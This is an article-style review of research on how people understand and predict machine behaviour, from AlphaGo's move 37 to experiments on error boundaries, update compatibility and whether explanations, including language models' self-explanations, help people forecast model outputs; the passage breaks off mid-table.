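# Human understanding of machine behaviour: whether people can follow what machines invent, and how to explain it to them

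## What it means to understand a machine

The study of how people understand machine behaviour draws on human-computer interaction, cognitive science and machine learning. Programmers once wrote all the rules their programs followed, so someone could explain, at least in principle, what a program was doing and why. Systems that learn from data or by trial and error form their own rules, store them as millions of numbers, and sometimes find strategies that nobody taught them. Researchers ask how well people can follow this behaviour and what helps them follow it better.

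The standard example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit, a common move that places a stone diagonally against an enemy stone, from the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind explains that players learn from a young age to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made this one on the fifth line, where the opponent can take a good deal of solid territory between that stone and the edge.

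Silver remembers players wondering whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake with move 37. According to a Go player's account in the LessWrong thread *what was so great about move 37*, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to a point that seemed more sensible. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build the program and was watching from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that many people in the room could not explain the move, and that they spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it.

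The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that a programmer had looked through the files and found odds of about one in ten thousand for the move, which AlphaGo's search through possible continuations had then moved to the top. "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it," he added. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous autumn, gives the same figure in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, but as the chance that a human player would choose the move. His reading fits AlphaGo's design. Silver (2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes a policy network that proposes moves, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what human players would do. So the figure measures how likely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was.

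Accounts still conflict over how much move 37 mattered. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, argued the day after the game that this shoulder hit made two of AlphaGo's other stones, the odd-looking moves 15 and 29, work together. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, disagrees in the LessWrong thread, writing that modern programs' evaluations of the position change little across those moves and that they rate other moves about equally high. This last account deserves the most weight, since anyone can download KataGo and rerun the position. Move 37 was good and startling, but it probably didn't win the game.

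### Predicting, explaining, using, checking

Someone who says that nobody understood move 37 could mean that nobody could predict it, that nobody could say why AlphaGo played it, that nobody could have used the same method in their own games, or that nobody could check that afternoon whether it was a good move.

A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers off the main road and down a back street at five on a Friday. A commuter who has seen this for months can predict the detour to the minute, but she does not know why it happens, could not plan a detour herself, and does not know whether this one saves time. Her brother works for the company and has read the log for one such Friday, when a queue at a level crossing changed the app's calculation. He can explain that choice, but he could not have predicted it, cannot find his way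 around town, and has never compared the log's estimate with the actual journey time. A courier has followed so many detours that she now turns off by feel when traffic thickens, even with the app off. She uses the app's method but cannot put it into words, the app still surprises her, and she has never timed herself. Two colleagues leave the office together and take different roads, and the one on the back street gets home first. They have checked the result for that evening, but they know nothing else about the app.

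Go players show the courier's pattern. Silver says the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of ordinary Go knowledge, so people do use it. KataGo's developer thinks that professionals who have a feel for such moves today got it by practising with the programs, mostly without reasons they could state. An amateur in the same thread describes a weaker version. Players at his level dropped whole opening variations because they heard that the programs rated them poorly, though most of those players lack the skill to see what is wrong with the variations.

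*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) draws a different distinction, between comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do something), each of which can be shallow or deep. ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence.) One of its examples is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles", counting down by one with each repetition. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat as long as the counter stays above zero, while one with deep comprehension notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, and deep enabledness is enough to fix the grammar. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to grow together, with complex actions regularly requiring some comprehension. But if KataGo's developer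 is right about the professionals, a Go player's skill can far exceed what the player can explain.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez distinguishes understanding why a model reached one decision, as the brother does, from understanding how the model works as a whole. He distinguishes both from functional understanding, which is knowing what the model does and what it is for, and which he thinks falls well short of the field's goal. Functional understanding can still be enough to predict what a model will do. Experimenters directly measure how accurately a person can predict a model's output, usually with and without an explanation, and call this simulatability.

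Checking differs from the others because it concerns the result and can be done without examining the machine. In mathematics it can even be done without human judgment, since in formal verification a program confirms that every step of a proof follows from stated axioms and rules. Go has no check this firm because nobody has solved the game, and the best available check on move 37 is a stronger machine's evaluation.

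### Explanations and mental models

An explanation is information given to a person to help them understand a machine's output or how it works. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) emphasise the person's understanding. Most readers can understand a small decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, but nobody can understand an enormous one, even though every question in it is visible. Showing how a machine works is therefore not enough to explain it, because whether someone understands depends on who they are and what they already know.

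A successful explanation changes a person's mental model, the working picture they use to predict what a system will do. Sokol and Flach adopt a distinction between functional and structural mental models. A person with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. A person with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and that current heats the filament. Either model is enough to light the room, but the functional one is little help when the bulb stays dark or when the person has to reason about another circuit, such as a toaster's.

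Explanations of machine-learning models come in a few common kinds, and the navigation app can serve for all of them:

- Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much each one counted: the queue at the crossing a great deal, the distance hardly at all.
- Examples show similar cases, such as three earlier Fridays on which the app chose the same street.
- Rules state a condition and an outcome: if the queue exceeds ten minutes, leave the main road.
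- A model's own words are a reason in ordinary language that the system itself generates, such as a message about an accident ahead.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) adds concept-based explanations, which replace raw inputs with the larger ideas that experts think in. For the app, such an explanation would refer to "school-run traffic" instead of the speeds of several hundred cars.

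Any of these can be wrong without the recipient being able to tell. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The message about an accident is plausible on any busy evening, even if the app was responding to something else. For move 37, the programmer's report of low odds and a search that overrode them came straight from AlphaGo's files, but it is of little use to a Go player who wants to know why the stone belongs there. Kierulf's reading of the board gives the player a reason they can understand, but nobody has shown that AlphaGo computed anything like it. KataGo's developer doubts that a practical verbal explanation of the move is possible, and suspects that most attempts would only stop people from asking.

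Sokol and Flach warn that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model, can be untrue to that model. Páez argues that a fully true explanation is not available, because nobody can trace a large neural network's particular successes and failures to causal paths through its layers. The sciences have the same problem, yet physicists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. Páez calls such models "felicitous falsehoods", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Accepting these simplifications seems right, but without some limit any soothing story would qualify. A reasonable limit is that a simplification should leave the person better at predicting the machine, or at telling its good outputs from its bad ones. Experimenters can test for that, though not by asking people whether they found the explanation convincing.

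### What people know and what machines know

All of this assumes that the machine contains something for a person to learn. Schut and colleagues describe what that might be with a picture of two overlapping sets, taken from their co-author Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind. H stands for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. Strictly, the sets contain representations, the internal distinctions from which knowledge and ability arise, but Schut and colleagues use "representations" and "knowledge" interchangeably. The overlap, M ∩ H, is shared knowledge, H − M is human-only knowledge, and M − H is machine-only knowledge.

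In the same interview, Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, spent 40 days in training and rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. These sequences belong to M ∩ H. Later it dropped some of them in favour of sequences that no human player knew, which belong to M − H. A possible example of H − M is Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game of the Seoul match, which helped him to his only win. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives it the same one-in-ten-thousand odds as move 37.

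Schut and colleagues complain that research on explaining models has mostly tried to fit M into its overlap with H by describing whatever a machine does in terms that people already have. They tested whether M − H exists and whether people can learn from it, working with AlphaZero (a chess-playing relative of AlphaGo) and four grandmasters. One weakness of this picture is that H is not one set. A strong amateur knows less than Lee Sedol, and KataGo's developer places move 37 on the same scale as the moves by top professionals that surprise strong amateurs. H also grows, and Silver's remark about the shoulder hit implies that the move has left M − H since 2016.

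Schut and colleagues name three possible origins of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Each may also make behaviour in M − H hard for an observer to follow.

It may be too long. Early chess engines ran on human knowledge of the game and won by examining orders of magnitude more variations than a person can. A grandmaster could follow any single line of that analysis without trouble. The choice of move rested on all the lines together, and nobody has the time or the memory for those. (Schut and colleagues leave sheer computing power out of what they call superhuman knowledge, but for someone trying to follow the machine the obstacle is real enough.)

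A machine may use unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Their example is the beak. A person who knows what a beak is can use the idea to pick out birds. Someone without the idea who watched a machine sort animals by their beaks would find the choices arbitrary, however slowly the machine worked. A machine concept is a regularity that a model uses in its decisions, whether or not people have a word for it. When they have no word for it, extra time does not help much. Schut and colleagues say that teaching people such concepts may require new language.

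A machine may also weigh familiar concepts differently. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row along the second line from the edge. According to a Go proverb, the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. The six stones gained only four points of territory and gave White both strength and influence. But they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both ends and took a winning advantage. Professionals use all of these ideas daily, but most would have rejected the sequence at once because they would have valued White's gains more highly.

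According to KataGo's developer, Move 37 is hard to understand mainly because a player must judge whether the resulting shapes will prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. The sequences that might follow it are short and obvious to a strong player. AlphaGo, whose policy network had learned from human games, needed a search to find the move, but a recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. The KataGo network may rely on a concept that no player has yet named, and the published analyses of the game do not settle whether it does.

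## How people predict a machine from watching it

Most people who use a machine never get an explanation of it, so they learn what to expect by watching what it does. Researchers call predicting a model's output on a given input "forward simulation". In many experiments, people only have to predict whether the output will be right, which is easier and is what someone needs to know before handing over a task.

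### From one answer to the next

Llama-2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, correctly answered an exam question in which people have a disposable income of $10,000, spend $8,000, and save $10 more for every extra $100 of income. They spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, but it is easy to divide 8,000 by 10,000 and conclude that they spend 80. The same model gave the wrong answer to ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), which equals −3.

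Someone who sees the economics answer infers an ability from it, perhaps "good with numbers", and assumes the model can do everything they think that ability covers, including sums with small whole numbers. This inference is nearly always sound for a person, because people learn to add long before they learn economics. Llama-2 did not learn in that order, so its success with the harder question did not guarantee that it could answer the easier one.

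*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. The paper calls this the human generalization function. To measure it, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics exams to puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

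Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. Seeing a model's answer about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't change how well people expect it to do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would shift beliefs, and showed people more of those. Given one pair that shifted beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. So people generalize in a regular way. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer is also more likely to change a person's mind than a right one (46 per cent against 32).

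They then compared BERT's estimates of these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. A model scores higher when people expect it to succeed where it succeeds and fail where it fails. Giving failures more weight represents a user who needs to be very sure before relying on the model. With equal weights, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it scored worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

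A gap of about a hundredth, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence for ranking the models, although the reversal drew attention. The low level of all eight scores matters more. A person who answered "fifty-fifty" to everything would score 0.5 at any weighting, and in the high-stakes setting people's expectations did worse than that. They gave every model better than even odds on the questions it got wrong.

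A better model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user soon notices, gives it only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user sees it handle the advanced material, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and sends it all three kinds of question. If the questions are evenly divided, a third of the answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that when one model can do everything another can and more, some choice of questions by users makes the better model perform worse, unless one of the models is always right or always wrong. The proof does not show how often real users choose questions that way.

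### Learning where a system errs

People in that survey saw one answer at a time. With longer practice they might learn a system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labels each one defective or not. A player could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that always gave the correct label and earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players could not learn the task itself and could make money only by learning when Marvin erred.

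One worker's record shows how such a mental model develops. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more money on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally seems to have realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Her first rule was too narrow because she had fitted it too closely to the first failure she saw. A worker can also make the rule too broad and distrust Marvin on all small shapes.

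Workers found it easier to learn where Marvin failed when the boundary was simple. They earned more when it failed only on, say, red squares than when it also failed on small circles, and they generally earned less as the objects gained more visible features. Workers also learned better when Marvin's errors were consistent. When it was always right outside its problem area and wrong 70 or 85 per cent of the time inside it, they still improved over the rounds. When it was also wrong 15 per cent of the time outside the area, they barely improved, and only about half made the better choice even late in the game.

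That last result may look worse than it is. At those odds, accepting Marvin's label outside the problem area earned an average of one cent, so workers had little reason to bother. But Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning in the other conditions look better than it was.

A machine's errors can look random to a person even when they follow a regular pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases may look identical to the user but differ in features the model uses, so the user cannot see why the model fails on only one of them. Users of language models see something similar when a model solves a riddle and then fails on a rewording of it.

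### When an update moves the errors

A user can learn correctly where a system errs, then lose the benefit when the system is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts, with 95 per cent accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate overall but errs on the elderly. Because she still trusts it on those patients, she makes mistakes she did not make before.

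They tested this in the Marvin game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through 150 rounds. When the new version made no new kinds of error, workers' scores rose. When its errors moved to objects that the old version had labelled correctly, scores fell below those of workers who had received no update, because people had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update:

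C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update introduces no new errors. In one test, researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The second version was clearly better overall, but its compatibility score was 0.40, meaning that it got 60 per cent of the cases the first had got right wrong. This was a drastic update, and milder ones may introduce fewer new errors.

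An update can also cause problems despite a high compatibility score. The doctor's old software is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and the new version for 980. If all 20 remaining errors affect elderly patients whom the old software handled correctly, the compatibility score C is still 930 ÷ 950, or about 0.98, even though every error is in a group she has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which an update is locally compatible only if it is right in every case where a particular user trusted the old version and that version was right. Few developers know when each user trusts the software, but they can penalise new errors during training. In these tests, doing so improved compatibility considerably before accuracy began to fall.

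### Experiments with newer systems

The systems in these studies are now outdated. Llama-2's trouble with sums is not evidence about current models, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they got used to the technology. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show mixed results on how much those inferences have changed.

People can predict some complex algorithms without any explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. Participants did well when the algorithm's concept was available (people recognise it), compact (it forms one idea rather than a combination of several) and aligned (people apply it as the algorithm does). An algorithm that ranks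 posts by how political they are could meet all three conditions even if it uses a huge language model to score them. When an algorithm failed any of the conditions, predictions were close to guessing, even for some algorithms that did little more than count words.

This account separates how complicated a machine is inside from how hard its behaviour is to predict. It also implies that watching should fail when the machine uses a concept people have no word for, because that concept is unlikely to be available to them. Popowski and colleagues claim that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Rankings of political posts are limited evidence for such a strong claim, though the pattern across 25 algorithms supports it.

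Results are worse when people must predict choices that depend on taste. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also leaned towards their own choice. The model that He and colleagues use to separate the two tendencies is short:

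prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the AI's departure from that average)

A perfect predictor has ρ = 0 and r = 1. As a made-up example, suppose people on average would put $40 into a risky investment, one participant would put in $60, and the AI puts in $70. If the participant's ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.2, she predicts $56, which is the sum of $30 (half of her own $60), $20 (half of the average $40) and $6 (a fifth of the $30 gap between the AI and the average). Her prediction is too close to both her own investment and the average. The data ruled out ρ = 0 and r = 1.

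People project their own tastes onto other people about as strongly as onto AI, but they predicted other people considerably more accurately. He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI predicted it better. Those participants had gained their experience in their own time, presumably on other kinds of task, so practice with feedback on these particular problems might still help.

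In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when such systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others they find hard. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. This was a small drop, given that at the error rates they had seen, a chance to use the tool would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. However, participants also had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so.

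Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. Bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Raux and Dreyfuss had earlier found that people rate a system's accuracy lower after it fails something easy. One explanation from Anthis and colleagues is that people don't mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, and here the errors all fell at one end of the scale.

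People's sense of difficulty does sometimes predict how well a machine will do. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models tried to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts rated the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. The models did better on the questions experts rated easier and more feasible, while the models' own ratings were a poor guide. The 2024 worry has therefore held up only in part. People still apply their expectations of humans to machines, but how badly this misleads them depends on the task, and experts may judge their own field quite well.

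### How far practice goes

The case for practice is strong when a machine behaves regularly, the user sees each result, and the relevant features are visible. People in the Marvin game learned the boundary under those conditions without any explanation. Practice also shows people how the machine actually behaves, whereas an explanation may be wrong.

Rare failures are harder to learn about from watching. If a system fails once in 500 uses, a person who has used it 100 times has about an 82 per cent chance of having seen no failure, and would need roughly 1,500 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. One failure still would not show the boundary between the cases the system handles and those it gets wrong, as the worker with the small red circle found. Meanwhile, every success gives the user more reason to stop checking.

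Telling people about a model's failures in advance can make up for some of this missing experience, though someone must first find the patterns in those failures. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught users which kinds of question a language model often gets wrong, and the users got better at anticipating its errors. The study found no such improvement in the accuracy of users and model working together, perhaps because a user who knows that an answer is suspect may still not know the right one.

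New behaviour is the hardest to predict, because nobody has seen examples of it. Professionals' long experience of Go led them to expect something other than move 37. None of the newer experiments tests anything close to this. They test single answers, choices, diagrams and rankings, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps and reach circumstances that neither its user nor its developer has watched it handle.

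## Whether explanations help people predict a machine

Watching a machine teaches people only about behaviour they have already seen, but an explanation might give them a rule that also covers cases nobody has watched. Researchers test this by measuring how much better people predict a machine after reading explanations of it. In most experiments, the improvement was small or too uncertain to distinguish from chance, though a few kinds of explanation clearly helped on particular data.

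### How the test works

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) set out a procedure that several later studies adapted. In its forward simulation test, a student studies 16 examples, each with an input, the correct answer and the model's output. She puts them away and predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. She then studies the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicts the model's output on the same new inputs again.

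Counterfactual simulation means predicting how a model's output changes when someone alters a known input. The student sees an input, the model's output and an edited input, and she predicts the output for the edited one. She does this once without an explanation of the original output and once with it. In one item, the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model rated both as positive.

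Either test gives the same measure:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a student correctly predicts the model's output for 20 of 32 reviews, reads the explanations, and gets 22 right the second time. Her accuracy rises from 62.5 to 68.75 per cent, a gain of 6.25 percentage points.

An experimenter can easily inflate the gain by accident. LIME, one of the methods Hase and Bansal tested, approximates a model around a single input with a short weighted sum, and its display includes the model's predicted output. If the experimenter printed a LIME explanation beside each of the 32 test reviews, the student could copy the output every time and score 100 per cent. Her score would rise by 37.5 points, but she would have learned nothing that helps her predict the model's output for a new review.

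Hase and Bansal prevent this in the forward test by explaining only the 16 study examples and hiding them while students predict. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays on screen but concerns the original input. The model's output changes for about half of the edited versions, so copying the original output scores about 50 per cent.

A student could also ignore the model and judge the reviews herself. The film-review model was right about 81 per cent of the time, so anyone who read reviews well would seem to understand it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and inputs that it got wrong.

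In their study, students always predicted without explanations first, so they may have done better the second time partly because they had studied the examples twice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object to this order and put each participant in only one condition. They also gave one group heat maps that looked like explanations but had nothing to do with the model, to check whether any picture would make people look harder.

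### What people gained

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict the behaviour of Vicki, a program that answers questions about photographs. Vicki had regular quirks, such as often naming the main colour of the whole scene when asked the colour of a small object. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 images with one question, such as "What time is it?", and used the first 50 for practice. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would be right, and others predicted its exact answer.

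Feedback during practice raised accuracy from about 63 to 76 per cent for workers predicting whether Vicki would be right, and from 21 to 51 per cent for those predicting its exact answer. Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three kinds: a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the image regions and words it weighted most, and a heat map made by a method called Grad-CAM. In most conditions workers could see the explanation while predicting, so any hints it gave about Vicki's answer should have raised their accuracy.

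The confidence chart may have held too little information. A small neural network trained on Vicki's scores for all 1,000 possible answers predicted its failures with 81 per cent accuracy, but one trained on only the top five scores was 61 per cent accurate. The heat maps had a different problem, which was that the researchers found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations when they tried the task themselves.

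Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on census records, where a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests with trained undergraduates. Two results passed the usual threshold for statistical significance:

- LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 points, from an average starting level of 71 per cent.
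- Prototypes, which show the known case that the model treats as most similar, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63 per cent.

No method clearly helped on film reviews, and combining all the methods did not clearly help anywhere. The tests were small, and most estimates were uncertain by about nine or ten points either way, so the tests could have missed real gains of five points. But the two successes came from twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the threshold by luck even if no explanation helped. It is safer to conclude that some explanations may help a little than to recommend LIME.

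In one failure from the study, the explanation left out what students needed to know. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version began with "teary" instead of "bittersweet" and ended with "vibrant with devoid events", and the model rated it negative. A method called Anchor, which looks for a condition that is enough to guarantee the output, had returned only the word "bittersweet". Students could learn from this what would keep the rating positive, but not what would happen without the word. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after students saw explanations for this item.

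Colin and colleagues found larger gains, but only on some images. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods that produce heat maps of the image regions behind a model's output. Participants saw the maps while learning but not while predicting. After three sessions, accuracy was as follows:

| Images | No explanation | Unrelated heat map | Six explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
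| Huskies and wolves | 63% | 61% | 68–84% |
| Leaves of different plants | 79% | 80% | 80–86% |
| Everyday photographs, half of them misclassified | 59% | 49% | 54–63% |

The model that sorted huskies from wolves had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Few people would guess this, but a heat map over the snow reveals it, and anyone can then apply the rule to the next picture. Grad-CAM worked best here, with 84 per cent, although it had not made Vicki any easier to predict. A heat map shows which parts of a picture a model uses but not how it uses them, and with the huskies, the location was nearly all people needed to know.

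The leaf task comes closest to testing whether people can follow a strategy the machine found for itself, since most people do not know which features distinguish one plant from another. Heat maps helped them somewhat. A botanist might have needed no help, so the result shows only that people can learn something new to them, not something new to everyone. No method clearly helped with the everyday photographs. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would be useful to people, but the complexity of a map better predicted where explanations failed.

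An explanation can also show the entire model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 998 people to estimate a model's price predictions for New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum, with each bathroom adding $350,000. Some participants saw a version that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight features. Half of each group saw the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices.

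People who could see the two-feature formula estimated its predictions much more accurately than anyone else. Those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. They could have worked out each prediction exactly from what was on their screens, but apparently they were unwilling to do eight multiplications. The researchers had predicted the first result and found the second in an unplanned analysis, but both results held when they repeated the test with 598 new people and lower prices. Being able to predict the simple model did not lead people to use its advice any better.

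The explanations that worked pointed to a few familiar things that a person could look for in the next case. Similarly, Popowski and colleagues found that people predict a feed-ranking algorithm well when its concept is familiar and compact. This pattern may also explain why LIME helped with census records but not with film reviews. Every record has the same fields, so what a student learns about the weight of education in one record applies to the next, while the words change from one review to another.

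People also could not tell which explanations were helping them. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although these raised accuracy on census records by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was almost the same. A weak link is possible, but a developer would learn very little from the ratings about whether an explanation worked.

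### When a language model explains itself

Readers have to work out the machine's rule for themselves from word weights and heat maps. A language model can write out a rule in ordinary sentences, either as step-by-step reasoning before it answers or as a justification afterwards. Researchers call both "self-explanations".

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then either predicts how the model would answer a new question or decides that they cannot tell. Chen and colleagues want explanations to be general, so that readers can infer answers to other questions, and precise, so that those inferences match what the model does. Precision alone would not be enough, since an explanation that lets readers infer almost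 nothing gives them few chances to be wrong.

This test measures accuracy only with the explanation present, so it cannot show how often readers would have guessed correctly without it. Some of its questions also depend on facts that the explanation leaves out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one, so the hummingbird is heavier. The reader must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills, which an explanation about hummingbirds and peas does not reveal.

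Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison and tested people as well as machines. The questions had yes-or-no answers and required some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

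Judging by their notes, participants did best when an explanation contained a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. One explanation about buying a Boeing 737 depended on every condition being met, and a participant could not tell what GPT-4 would conclude once a condition had changed. Sometimes an explanation made predictions worse. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

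Mayne and colleagues report a more favourable result. They had 18 language models classify records about patients, employees, bank customers and others from seven public datasets, for example by whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models acted as predictors. Each saw a record, the classifying model's answer, and a second record that differed in one or two features, such as age or type of chest pain. It predicted the classifying model's answer to the second record, first without that model's explanation of its earlier answer and then with it.

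Explanations helped for all 18 models, with average gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. A predictor that already does well has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the student with the film reviews, this is 6.25 ÷ 37.5, or about 17 per cent, so the explanations removed about a sixth of her errors. By this measure, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent for the 18 models and were about 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's human participants.

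The gains also varied by subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes records to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model being explained, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation.

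### Why the results differ

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth ran a further test in which three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. A larger language model, GPT-5-mini, had to predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. All of these experiments compare predictions with and without explanations, so their gains can go side by side:

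| Study | What the predictor had to do | Who predicted | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Predict the answer to a related yes-or-no question | 28 people | 2 |
| The same study | The same, on a larger set of questions | A weaker and a stronger language model | about 31 and 15 |
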